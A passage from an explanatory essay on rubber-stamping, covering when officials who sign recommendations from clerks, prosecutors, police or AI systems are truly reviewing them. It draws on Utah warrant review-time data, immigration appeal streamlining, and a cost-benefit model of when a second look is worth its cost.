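# Rubber-stamping by human decision-makers: when approving an automated recommendation is a legitimate design and when it is a failure of oversight

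## What rubber-stamping is

Rubber-stamping is when someone with formal authority to decide adopts another's recommendation without serious second thought. People accuse judges, ministers, agency heads and company boards of it, and lately American presidents who sign documents with an autopen, a signing machine. Legal scholars wrote little about the subject until Adam Samaha, a law professor, published "Rubber Stamps" in the Independent Law Journal in 2025. In the abstract, reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he calls such arrangements disreputable yet "terrifically common in government".

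In Dorf on Law's *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (2018), a former law clerk describes how the federal trial court in Atlanta handled motions, which are requests for a ruling, often one that ends the case. A clerk took the completed filings, decided how the motion should come out, wrote an opinion and put it on the judge's desk. By the author's account, eleven of the court's twelve judges worked this way. Over two years, his own judge reviewed and signed all but two of his drafts without changing a word. It is unclear whether the judge was making the decisions himself or only approving the clerk's.

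### Signing and deciding

Samaha distinguishes two things that the word "decide" covers, as Daniel Walters explains in his 2026 review of the article for Jotwell. Actual power is doing the work of a decision and settling its outcome in practice. Formal authority is the legal power to make the decision binding, usually by signing it. The clerk in the Atlanta chambers had a great deal of actual power but no formal authority, so his opinion was not binding until the judge signed it.

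A signature can matter a great deal even when the signer changes nothing in the text. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* describes state courts that review death sentences after conviction and adopt the factual findings prosecutors have drafted for them. Once the judge signs, one party's account of the facts becomes the court's own findings, and other courts must defer to them in later appeals.

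With the two notions separated, three arrangements are possible.

| Arrangement | Who does the deciding | Who makes it binding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | The holder of formal authority | The same person | A judge studies the filings and writes the ruling |
| Delegated judgment | Another actor | That other actor | A minister gives a regional office the power to grant permits in its own name |
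| Rubber stamp | A recommender | The holder of formal authority, without serious second thought | A judge signs a clerk's draft unread |

In both independent and delegated judgment, whoever makes the decision also answers for it. An applicant rejected by a regional office, for example, knows whom to blame. In rubber-stamping, the recommender effectively makes the decision, but formal authority stays with the person who signs it, who may know very little about the case.

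Students of government noticed this split long before Samaha. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes it in imperial China, using the Latin terms *auctoritas* for the right to decide and *potestas* for the capacity to process information and so to govern. One of its examples shows that someone can hold actual power without drafting anything. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used the eunuchs of the inner court as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to prioritize some reports to the throne and withhold others. This let them decide which problems the emperor treated as urgent, without always needing to falsify documents.

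Niu offers the history as a template for a mechanism, which is about as much as a few episodes can support. But the mechanism is plausible, and it shows a limit of the term "rubber-stamping". An emperor who thought hard about every report on his desk was not rubber-stamping, but someone else had still arranged the pile. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same observation about research teams, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right of approval. A reviewer can therefore review a draft diligently and still have little control over the outcome.

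### Where the borders blur

Real arrangements are harder to classify than the table suggests. Walters notes that many could pass for either delegated judgment or a rubber stamp, and that much depends on how thoughtless the review is. Thoughtlessness varies by degree. One official might read only the summary and the last page, while another reads everything, but quickly and late in the day. The "serious second thought" standard rules out an official who reads nothing, but it does not set how many minutes to spend on a file, and no one has a figure that would suit both a parking appeal and a deportation.

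Whether someone who checks only the unusual cases is rubber-stamping depends on whether we judge each approval or the overall policy. A supervisor who signs ninety routine drafts unread and studies the ten unusual ones has rubber-stamped ninety files, but her policy reflects a considered judgment about where her attention does the most good. It then matters a lot who picks out the unusual drafts. If she does it herself, using a test she understands, she has at least glanced at every file. If the recommender does it, she relies on it both to write the drafts and to flag the ones that need her attention.

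Rubber-stamping can also rest on trust built up over years. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models a boss and a subordinate who deal with each other repeatedly. In its models, the boss cannot hand over formal authority inside the organisation but can promise to ratify whatever the subordinate chooses. The promise is credible only because the boss would lose a reputation for not interfering by breaking it. In one version, the boss learns about each project before ratifying it and may go back on the promise. In another, the boss knows only how past projects turned out and must either rubber-stamp the new one or veto it.

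Neither boss fits the table well. The informed boss, who signs a project she dislikes to keep her word, has given it serious second thought but has committed herself not to act on it. Calling this delegated judgment also seems wrong, since she could refuse tomorrow and the refusal would hold. The boss who knows only the track record has thought about the recommender but not the recommendation. Under the working definition, this probably doesn't count as "serious second thought" about a decision, because the boss has formed no view of the decision itself. The definition doesn't settle whether signing on trust is a bad idea.

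*Rubber stamp errors*, a forum post on organisational culture, treats the absence of rubber-stamping as a warning sign. It argues that if nobody in a group simply approves anything, the members don't trust each other enough to hand over meaningful work, or know each other well enough to guess what the others want. This argument is persuasive for a team of colleagues, but less so for a court, where the person harmed by a wrong ruling never chose to trust the clerk.

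Even in the standard example of delegated judgment, the line between delegation and rubber-stamping is unclear. Walters gives *Chevron*, the doctrine under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024. In his account, power and authority over the statute's meaning moved together from courts to agencies. But a judge still entered the judgment in every such case, and a critic could have called that a rubber stamp in the ordinary sense of the term.

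### Agreement is weak evidence

One way to define rubber-stamping is by results, so that a reviewer who always agrees is a rubber stamp. *Characteristics of a Rubber Stamp Board* (2024), a study of the board of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, comes close to this definition. It requires a very high rate of approval in the board's votes and at least one approved proposal that was a poor decision. This is convenient because an outsider can check both conditions from the minutes and the aftermath, without knowing what any director was thinking.

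The test misclassifies some boards. A board that usually agrees with management meets both conditions when it makes an honest mistake, even if it read every paper and argued for hours. A board that reads nothing but happens to have excellent managers fails the second condition, so it doesn't count as a rubber stamp. If the complaint about rubber-stamping is that nobody with authority considered the matter, the board that reads nothing is the clearer case.

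You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. If the reviewer never overrides a correct recommendation, it equals the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a recommender gets 2 recommendations in 100 wrong and a careful reviewer catches both. The override rate is 2 percent. If the recommender instead gets 20 in 100 wrong and a reviewer who barely reads them catches a tenth of the errors, the override rate is still 2 percent, but the reviewer has approved 18 bad decisions.

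The Atlanta judge who changed two drafts in two years may have been reviewing them all along, as his clerk says he was. The drafts may have been sound, or the clerk may have learned how the judge thought and written what he would have written, in which case the judge kept some of the actual power. But a judge who only skimmed the drafts might also have changed just two, so the number of changes doesn't show whether he reviewed them.

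Agreement with a draft should look more suspicious when the drafter has a stake in the outcome. The Death Penalty Information Center reports a 2018 study of capital cases in Harris County, Texas, in which judges adopted the prosecutors' findings of fact 96% of the time. A law clerk works for the judge and has no stake in who wins, but a prosecutor is one of the two sides, and it would be surprising if one side had the facts right that often. The Center also says that in many cases courts signed such orders without checking for typos or changing the headings. A judge who leaves the prosecutor's heading on a judicial order probably hasn't read it carefully. These signs are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping because they bear on whether the judge thought about the decision, but they appear only when a reviewer is careless enough to leave them.

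An organisation chart is even weaker evidence of whether a reviewer exercises judgment. At the journal that published Samaha's article, judicial clerks and students do the initial screening and the editing, and a board of professors does the final screening of each published article, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Faculty-Run Independent Law Journal Looking for Editors* (2026). The professors could be judging each article themselves or simply approving what the first screeners chose. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats human approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. An outsider can check whether reviewers have these powers. Reviewers without them have little basis for judgment, but those who have them can still approve without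 reading, so the powers show only that review was possible.

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes Samaha, who acknowledges that defining rubber-stamping is a conceptual challenge and verifying it is a separate, empirical one. Defining it by the decision-maker's thinking makes it harder to verify, but the alternative is a definition that is easy to apply and picks out the wrong people.

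### When the recommender is a machine

Rubber-stamping does not require software. An automated recommendation is a proposed decision, or part of one, that software produces and a person with formal authority then approves, changes or rejects. It takes one of three forms, which differ in how much work they leave for that person.

A score is a number, such as the estimated probability that a claimant qualifies for a benefit. The reviewer still has to turn it into a yes or no and find reasons for the decision. A proposed outcome supplies the yes or no. In one method Pasquale describes, software compares the new case with past filings and recommends the result that the most similar cases received. The third form is a drafted decision with reasons, which the reviewer may only have to sign. Such drafts became easy to produce with generative AI, software that composes new text from patterns in the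 text it was trained on.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, which Pasquale discusses, is a clear example of a drafted decision. The state's employment department would use a Google cloud service to process hearing transcripts and evidence and generate an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. At least one human referee would then review the recommendation, and sign and issue it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise the document and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The department hoped to cut the time needed for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If those five minutes include the referee's review, the referee would have very little time to check the transcript.

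Some automated recommendations come with a short reason, which puts them between a bare outcome and a full draft. That reason can fill the required space on a form while containing very little analysis. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency fed descriptions of hundreds of federal humanities grants into the chatbot ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT returned labels with short rationales. It flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an "inclusive and impactful experience", and its entire analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy was "#DEI". The staff adopted the outputs wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants.

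A fuller draft brings a different problem. As Niu notes, approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The same was true of the Atlanta clerk's opinions, but the clerk had read the filings, and the judge could walk down the hall and ask him about them.

Full automation differs from all of these arrangements because the system makes the decision bind with no person involved at the time. In Pasquale's example, a camera records a car running a red light, a computer identifies the violation and the ticket goes out. He finds this legitimate when the stakes are low, the facts are simple and the driver can appeal to a person reasonably soon. People chose the rule and installed the camera, but nobody reviews the individual ticket before it goes out, so nobody can rubber-stamp it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats recommending an action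 and executing it as different responsibilities, and says that permission to act directly removes an opportunity for prior review.

There is a middle ground here too, and an office can drift into it without changing the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two ways of using the same recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a human manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, they become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. A default assignment takes effect if nobody objects, and the manager's signature, if the procedure still requires one, records that lack of objection.

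Signing a decision without reading it is easy to describe but hard to detect, and calling it rubber-stamping does not show that anything is wrong with it. Samaha thinks the case against the practice in government is "surprisingly limited", though many of the people affected by these decisions would disagree. An account of when signing without review is acceptable has to cover both the judge in Atlanta with a trusted clerk and the referee in Nevada with a machine-written ruling, and it has to be useful to someone who cannot know what either one was thinking.

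## How closely overworked judges and officials review what they sign

Few offices record how long a reviewer looked at a file before signing it, but Utah's courts do for search warrants. Police officers there apply through an electronic system called e-Warrants, which logs to the second when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used those logs in *Unwarranted Warrants?* to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

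When police apply for a search warrant, an officer recommends the search and a judge reviews the recommendation. The officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, using a template for the standard wording. The judge must find probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The person whose home or phone the police want to search almost never knows about the application, so nobody argues against it.

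### Three minutes a warrant

The system records when the officer submits the application, when the judge first opens it, when the judge decides and when the officer serves the warrant. Review time is the gap between opening and deciding, so it excludes the hours an application sits unopened. The Utah figure still overstates the time judges spend reading the affidavit, because it includes editing and issuing the warrant, as well as interruptions such as a phone call taken with the file open. The analysis excludes seventeen reviews that lasted more than sixty hours and relies mainly on medians, since some very long reviews remained.

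The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. Approvals took a median of 2:50, and a tenth of them took less than a minute. Denials took a median of 6:54, although in theory they should be quicker, because a judge can deny an application over one missing element but must find every element to approve it. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve when they open a file and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Paperwork may also explain part of the gap. A judge who denies an application has to give a reason, while the warrant for an approval arrives mostly filled in, so approving is less work even for a judge who reads every word.

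Judges reviewed warrants at a similar pace before electronic filing. The article cites a 1985 study in which Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings, which lasted a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

Overwork seems to be part of the explanation. Utah has about five trial judges per 100,000 people, while the national average is about ten. Warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. During the warrant shift, which Utah judges call "Signing Week", a judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, bail decisions and first appearances, and some of the requests come late at night.

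But reviewing warrants takes up little of a judge's day. The busiest district, which includes Salt Lake County, received about 15 applications a day and typically had one judge on call. At the median pace, reviewing them would take about 45 minutes. Spending twice as long on each application would add another 45 minutes to each day of the shift, which would be burdensome but possible. A judge with a bail decision waiting at midnight may still have good reason to hurry. The article's regressions don't test this directly because they don't include how many other requests were pending.

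### Whether the judges read the affidavits

The median approved affidavit was 979 words long. Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, so reading it would take just over four minutes, longer than the median approval took. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, so the study compared review times with reading speeds of up to 650 words a minute. Even at that speed, a substantial share of reviews were too short for the judge to have read the whole affidavit. The study concludes that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

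Judges who saw early results objected that much of an affidavit doesn't need reading, such as the boilerplate and the "hero statement" about the officer's training and career. The researchers then used a language model to pick out the factual parts, which had a median length of 465 words. Reading that many words takes about two minutes at an ordinary speed, which is less than the median approval time. This weakens the finding more than the article acknowledges, because a judge who went straight to the facts could have read a typical application properly in the time the logs show. Many other reviews were still too short for a judge to read even the factual parts.

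Easy cases lower the median approval time only slightly. Drunk-driving warrants are formulaic, and urgent because alcohol leaves the blood, and judges approved them in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. Excluding them raises the overall median only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmissions adds three seconds. Excluding affidavits nearly identical to others lowers the median slightly, to about 2 minutes 40 seconds, which suggests that judges did not approve near-copies faster than other warrants.

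If judges read what they sign, longer affidavits should take longer to review. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, or 0.066 counting only the facts, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper treats this as effectively zero. I would put less weight on it, because a few files left open for hours can distort a correlation of this kind, and the sample still included an approval that took 43 hours.

 

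In regressions that control for the district, the judge's background and the type of crime, every ten extra words added about one second to the review. That is 600 words a minute, about the speed at which people scan a page for particular words, and it is better suited to finding information than to weighing it. The medians by type of crime also show that judges spent longer on longer affidavits. Motor vehicle affidavits had a median of 659 words and took 1 minute 58 seconds to approve, while those for vice and morals offences had 1,416 words and took 3 minutes 49 seconds.

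The fastest reviews are harder to defend. Judges finished 3,684 reviews in a minute or less. Excluding drunk-driving warrants and resubmissions, the affidavits they approved that quickly had a median length of 1,008 words, slightly above the overall median, which suggests that the judges weren't just saving time on easy files. In a random sample of forty of these affidavits, one gave nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to justify a night-time "no-knock" raid, in which police enter without announcing themselves. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, though reading it in full in that time would have required about 3,500 words a minute. In another, the officer had listed a phone in the field for the premises, and the judge took 39 seconds to issue a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" without specifying whose it was.

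The article also examines a random sample of 231 approved warrants from the full set and identifies several with thin grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a passenger seat and wanted DNA swabs from two suspects, but the affidavit didn't explain what the DNA would show. The article doesn't give an error rate.

### Why the authors don't call it a rubber stamp

On first submission, judges approved 89.9 percent of applications and denied 6.2 percent, and officers withdrew the other 3.9 percent before a decision. Excluding withdrawals, the first-round approval rate was between 93 and 94 percent (the article gives two slightly different figures). After officers revised and resubmitted applications, the final approval rate was 97 percent of all warrants, or 98 percent excluding withdrawals.

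The 98 percent approval rate is the most striking figure but the least informative, because it includes applications that a judge first refused and signed only after the officer repaired them. About 7 percent of all warrants were approved only after an earlier denial or withdrawal. Judges refused about 6 percent of applications on first review, roughly three times the share they ultimately refused.

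De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that Utah's judges are not engaged in "pure" rubber-stamping, partly because they deny some applications and partly because they differ in ways that judges who signed everything would not. Some approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80 percent. Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The odds of approval were about 0.4 times as high for judges with law degrees as for those without, and about 0.7 times as high for former prosecutors as for other judges. The researchers warn against reading these differences in odds as causal, and the article is inconsistent on whether former prosecutors also took longer.

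This is a good argument about the Utah judges as a group, but it shows little about any single approval. A judge can refuse six applications in a hundred and still sign fifty of the others without careful thought. The study suggests that judges who approve everything may be treating review as a formality. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in December 2025, found its concerns persuasive and thought that other states probably had the same shortcomings. It is a separate question whether a judge who signs in 46 seconds has abandoned the judicial role in the legal sense.

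The biggest gap in the data is the text of denied and withdrawn affidavits. The state agencies don't keep these for long, so the researchers could get only approved ones and couldn't compare what judges refused with what they signed. They also had no independent measure of how many applications met the legal standard or of how long a proper review should take.

### One-member appeals at the immigration board

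The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. Its members have better reason to trust the material they review than a judge reading a police affidavit does. The immigration judge is supposed to be neutral and has held a hearing, and the immigrant can explain in the appeal what went wrong.

In 1999 the Department responded to an "enormous and unprecedented" rise in the Board's caseload by letting a single member affirm a result without writing an opinion, a procedure that became known as streamlining. It reasoned in the Federal Register (1999) that in many appeals one person can reliably tell that the result was correct. The Department amended the rules in August 2002, and Attorney General John Ashcroft also cut the Board from 23 members to 11.

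The proposed reform also put members under time pressure. It set deadlines for decisions and required annual performance reviews to report whether members had met them, according to a summary from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). A lawsuit complaint published by AILA alleged that the Department had meanwhile used internal memoranda to extend one-member affirmances beyond the more limited categories it had described as suitable in 1999, even to "life or death asylum cases".

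De Figueiredo and colleagues cite earlier work by de Figueiredo and others, which found that judges facing a deadline decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes. They also cite an unpublished study by Jonathan Petkun, which found that judges decided faster but had mixed results on mistakes.

An affirmance without opinion gives outsiders very little to examine. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* described a Colombian man named Larrea, who argued that he had met a ten-year residency requirement. A Board member, Kevin Ohlson, turned him down without explanation. "There's no way of knowing whether he read the file," said Larrea's lawyer. She was right, because an unexplained denial looks the same whether or not the member read the file.

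The pace of review became an issue in *Albathani v. INS* (2003). Marwan Youssef Albathani, a Maronite Christian from Lebanon, sought asylum because he feared Hezbollah. An immigration judge refused him, and the Board affirmed without an opinion. Judge Lynch wrote for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, that his case raised a challenge to streamlining that the court had not faced before. The court rejected the challenge, but in a sentence it corrected six days later, it wrote that the record of the hearing "could not be reviewed in ten minutes". A member who spent ten minutes on each appeal would decide 48 in an eight-hour day, but would not be reading hearing records in full.

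A member with only ten minutes could still do a useful review by reading the immigration judge's decision and the immigrant's brief, then checking the disputed pages of the transcript. This review is narrower and depends on the brief pointing to the right pages, so it works worst for someone who appeals without a lawyer.

In *Denko v. INS*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same procedure as constitutional, over the immigrant's objection that without a separate Board decision the court of appeals had nothing to review. The Third Circuit reviewed how the Board had used the procedure in the case of a refugee named Smriko, and found that a Board member had acted arbitrarily by affirming without opinion. Smriko had argued that this kept the Board from interpreting the statute at issue.

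The outcomes of these appeals don't show how carefully members reviewed them. Giza (2018) reports in *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration* that single members ruled for the immigrant in 7 percent of their decisions between 2004 and 2006, and considers the difference between one-member and three-member review significant. But a screening panel first decides which appeals go to a single member. If it picks the weak ones, even a careful member would reject most of them. The low success rate could come from hasty review, good screening or both.

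Hasty decisions at one level can also lead to less careful review at the next. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bert Huang of federal appeals courts that received a surge of immigration cases after the September 11 attacks. Huang's results suggest that these courts began to find fewer problems in trial court rulings in unrelated civil cases. This is better evidence about overwork than the Utah figures, because the extra work came from a separate set of cases.

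### What a 98 percent approval rate can mean

As with the Atlanta clerk's drafts, a 98 percent approval rate could mean that the judge isn't reading the applications or that they are sound, perhaps because prosecutors screened them first. The rate could also be high because the police expect the judge to refuse weak applications and have learned not to file them. The override rate doesn't measure this deterrent effect. If the judge stopped reading, the rate might not change at first, but officers would eventually notice and start filing weaker applications.

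Some Utah officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift. If this sends weaker applications to lenient judges, strict judges see stronger ones and approve a larger share. The gap between judges' approval rates would then understate how much they differ in strictness. Override rates for automated systems are ambiguous too, although their recommendations aren't normally timed to reach a lenient reviewer.

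Very short review times are the most useful evidence of how closely someone read a file. Nobody can weigh 2,700 words in 46 seconds, but someone who had a file open for ten minutes may have read it for only one. The times have to come from a log because reviewers often misjudge how long they take. The Utah researchers found judges "genuinely shocked" that any review took less than a minute, and suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend.

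A court could also gauge how closely judges review warrants by comparing each officer's draft with the warrant the judge issued. Uncorrected mistakes, like the prosecutors' headings that judges left on their own orders, are better evidence of poor review than a lack of edits. The researchers found numerous Utah warrants with missing addresses or bad grammar, mostly because the judge seemed to have reused the officer's exact words.

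Planted errors would be the best test of the reviewer. A court could plant applications it knew were defective, with a safeguard to stop the police from acting on them, and count how many the judge refused. This would measure the judge's catch rate directly, regardless of how many ordinary applications are defective. Suppose a judge refuses half of the planted applications and 6 percent of the ordinary ones. If the planted errors resemble real ones and the judge never refuses a sound application, about 12 percent of the ordinary applications were defective and the judge approved half of those. De Figueiredo and colleagues propose a milder version, in which a second judge would review an hour of a colleague's decisions as they happen. Disagreement between the two would be informative, but it wouldn't show which judge was right.

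Even a reviewer who catches every error visible on the page can miss a lie. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid. The judge who had approved the no-knock warrant reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. Investigators later found that officers had lied to get the warrant, which a slower reading might not have exposed. But a careful reader could have seen that the affidavit offered little or no evidence to justify a no-knock entry.

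Counting later reversals is easy but can make review look better than it is. One study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties found that defendants asked a court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 percent of the cases and succeeded in 0.69 percent. These numbers reflect how rarely defendants challenge searches as well as how often the searches are lawful. A search that finds nothing may never lead to a criminal case where someone could challenge it.

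A better measure of judges' review would be how often police find what the warrant lists. In two surveys, judges said that probable cause requires, on average, 45 to 50 percent certainty. If searches succeeded only a tenth of the time, judges would probably be approving many weak applications. A high success rate would be harder to interpret, since good police work could produce it even without careful review by the judge.

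A researcher could test whether a judge's review helps by checking whether officers file stronger applications when a stricter judge takes over. If they do, they are responding to the judge. If the applications stay the same whoever is on duty, something other than the judge determines their quality, and the approval rate mostly reflects how the police prepare them.

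## When approving without a second look is a sound design

Careful review takes time and doesn't always improve the decision. Reviewers miss mistakes and sometimes change a recommendation that was right. For some kinds of cases, an office may do better if the person with formal authority approves the recommendation without reviewing it.

Samaha defends a good deal of rubber-stamping on grounds like these. In the abstract that Notice & Comment reprinted, he goes beyond "self-interested schemes", such as an official's wish to let someone else take the blame, to give three better reasons. Rubber-stamping may produce good enough decisions at a tolerable cost, help officials live with a law that stops them from handing a decision over, or help an office cope with more decisions than its officials can study. The abstract gives these reasons in a single sentence, and most of the detail here comes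 from Walters's review in Jotwell.

### Cost, law and overload

Every way of organising decisions takes time, money and attention, and affects how often and how badly the decisions are wrong. Walters presents Samaha's view as a trade-off between those resources and the quality of the decisions. An official with a few important decisions and a great many minor ones can rationally sign the minor ones without reviewing them.

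The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit make the general argument in *Second-Order Decisions*, which is about strategies people adopt in advance to avoid thinking through every choice. They recommend the strategy that minimises the burden of making decisions plus the harm from errors, taking into account the number, size and kind of errors. Judging each case individually would usually be best if it took no effort, but because it does, a crude rule can be better. In one of their examples, officials who decide American disability benefits rely on rules because they have so many decisions to make, and some errors are tolerable because judging every case individually would be so burdensome.

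Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit classify decision strategies by how much thought they take beforehand and on the spot. A firm rule is "High-Low", and flipping a coin is "Low-Low". Rubber-stamping can be either. One official might spend a month checking a clerk's work, decide which cases the clerk can handle, and then sign those drafts unread. Another might sign drafts unread without ever having checked the clerk's work. Their signatures look the same, but only the first official has any reason to think the results are acceptable.

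It also matters what would make the official stop and read. Suppose her policy is to sign unless the case involves a child. If this is a rule with an exception, she has to check for a child before she signs. If it is what Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call a presumption, she can sign unless someone shows her that there is one. The presumption saves her effort because other people do the checking, but it only works if someone knows about the child and has a chance to tell her. In the Utah warrant system, nobody could speak up for the person whose home the police wanted to search.

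Samaha's legal reason applies when the law assigns a decision to a particular official and doesn't let her delegate it. For example, a statute might require a minister who knows nothing about fishing to approve every fishing licence herself. She can't transfer that power to the licensing office, but she can let the office do the work and sign the result. Walters mentions a real case, *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), in which the Supreme Court found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had appointed its in-house judges improperly. Commission officials then repaired the defect by ratifying the judges' past decisions, which supplied the authority the judges had lacked.

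The strength of this reason depends on why the law names the official. If the statute names the minister only because ministers sign everything, little is lost when she doesn't read the licences. But the law requires a judge to sign search warrants so that a judge will assess whether the police should be allowed to search someone's home. A judge who signs without reading follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. Samaha himself calls adaptations to law and overload "second-best".

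Walters quotes Samaha's description of overloaded officials, who face "information firehoses" without the "resources and willingness" to exercise their full authority personally. Unwillingness is a weaker excuse than a lack of resources, since it covers an official who could read the files but would rather not. Walters accepts that hiring more people would often eliminate the rubber stamp, but thinks modern governments often can't do it.

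The Justice Department cut the membership of the Board of Immigration Appeals by more than half within a few years of complaining about the Board's caseload. A Board member with too many appeals has a fair excuse for reading them quickly, but the Department has a much weaker one because it chose how many members would share the work.

### What a second look is worth

A short formula shows when review is worth its cost. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that review corrects a wrong one and *f* the chance that it spoils a right one. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong outcome and *c* the cost of reviewing one file. Review pays when

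*qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fL* > *c*

The first term is what the office can expect to save when the reviewer corrects mistakes, and the second is what it can expect to lose when the reviewer introduces new ones. The difference is the gain per file, and review is worthwhile only if that gain exceeds the cost of reviewing the file.

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and pays a careful reviewer $25 to check each one. She corrects 25 of the wrong recommendations but wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct ones. The office therefore spends $25,000 to reduce the number of wrong outcomes from 50 to 44.

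If each mistake costs $2,000, review saves an average of only $12 a file, which is less than it costs. If each mistake costs $40,000, review saves $240 a file, and the office should pay for it. Review breaks even when a mistake costs about $4,200.

Now suppose the reviewer is in a hurry. She corrects only 10 percent of the wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 0.5 percent of the right ones. Her new mistakes almost cancel out her corrections, so even if each mistake costs $40,000, the gain is only $10 a file.

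| Review | Loss from a wrong outcome | Gain per file | Cost per file | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $2,000 | $12 | $25 | −$13 |
| Careful | $40,000 | $240 | $25 | $215 |
| Hurried | $40,000 | $10 | $25 | −$15 |
| Hurried, at a lower cost | $40,000 | $10 | $5 | $5 |

The table includes a hurried review at $5 a file because a hurried look should cost less than a careful one. It just about pays for itself, but when the stakes are high, the office could spend the same money much better by carefully reviewing one file in five, chosen at random, and having the official sign the others unread. This would gain an average of $48 a file across the whole pile, nearly five times as much as glancing at every file.

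The chance of spoiling a good recommendation, *f*, is easy to forget. When 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, the right ones outnumber them 19 to 1. A reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one, or she makes the results worse, even if she works for free. In the example, the careful reviewer is 25 times as likely and the hurried one 20 times.

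As the recommender improves, the same review can start to do more harm than good. If only 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, the careful reviewer corrects 10 mistakes in 1,000 files and makes nearly 20 new ones. At $40,000 a mistake, her review causes a net loss of $384 per file, not counting her pay. A sensible reviewer would presumably notice and overrule less often, but she may not know how good the recommender has become.

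Reviewing fewer files can even give better results than reviewing them all. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 files with 50 mistakes, 100 files are unusual and contain 23 of the mistakes, while the other 900 are routine and contain 27. Carefully reviewing only the unusual files leaves about ten fewer wrong outcomes than reviewing none. If the reviewer also checks the routine files, she introduces more mistakes there than she corrects, adding about four wrong outcomes overall. The supervisor who signs ninety routine drafts and studies ten unusual ones may be getting the most accurate results as well as saving time, provided that somebody can tell which drafts are unusual.

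If an overloaded official has time for only 100 careful reviews, reading a minor file costs $240 rather than $25, because it takes the place of a serious file whose review would have gained $240. This is the best version of the overload argument, and it supports moving attention to the serious files, not reading every file badly.

Among other simplifications, the formula treats spoiling a right recommendation as equally harmful to missing a wrong one, which often isn't true. Utah's officers could fix a denied warrant application and resubmit it, so a mistaken denial might only cause a delay. If a spoiled recommendation costs $400 while an uncorrected error still costs $2,000, the gain from careful review rises from $12 a file to about $42, which makes review worthwhile even at the lower stakes.

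The formula also treats the recommender's error rate as fixed. If recommenders learn that nobody reads their work, they may become careless. In the low-stakes example, review would become worthwhile if mistakes rose from 50 to 57 in 1,000. An office could easily miss such a small change, especially if it has stopped checking. It needs to review some cases carefully to find out what *q* is. Experiments with automated recommendations give some idea of *d* and *f*, though not for every office.

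The office saves the $25 by skipping a review, while the person it decided about usually bears most of the $2,000 or $40,000, so an office that looks only at its own budget will skip too many reviews. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also warn against treating their sum of decision costs and error costs as a simple cost-benefit analysis, because boredom, guilt and different kinds of error have no common scale. They treat responsibility separately, since people may want to take a decision themselves even if someone else would make it better, and a failure of responsibility is different in kind from a wrong result.

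The formula is harder to apply to an asylum appeal, because few people would put a dollar figure on sending someone back to be killed. But whatever the figure is, it is so large that the cost of reading the file hardly matters, so saving money is not a good reason to sign unread. The only other reason under the formula is that the reviewer would make the results worse, and an office that relies on this reason should have evidence for it.

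### Deferring to someone who knows more

Reviewers can spoil good decisions because they know less than the person who made them. In a preliminary draft, *A Theory of Claim Resolution*, Baker and Kornhauser (2019) model how a rational reviewer should handle this problem. An agent, such as a trial judge, decides whether a claim is valid, and a principal, such as an appeals court, affirms or reverses. In the model, reviewing the decision takes no time or effort, so the principal must have some other reason to rubber-stamp it.

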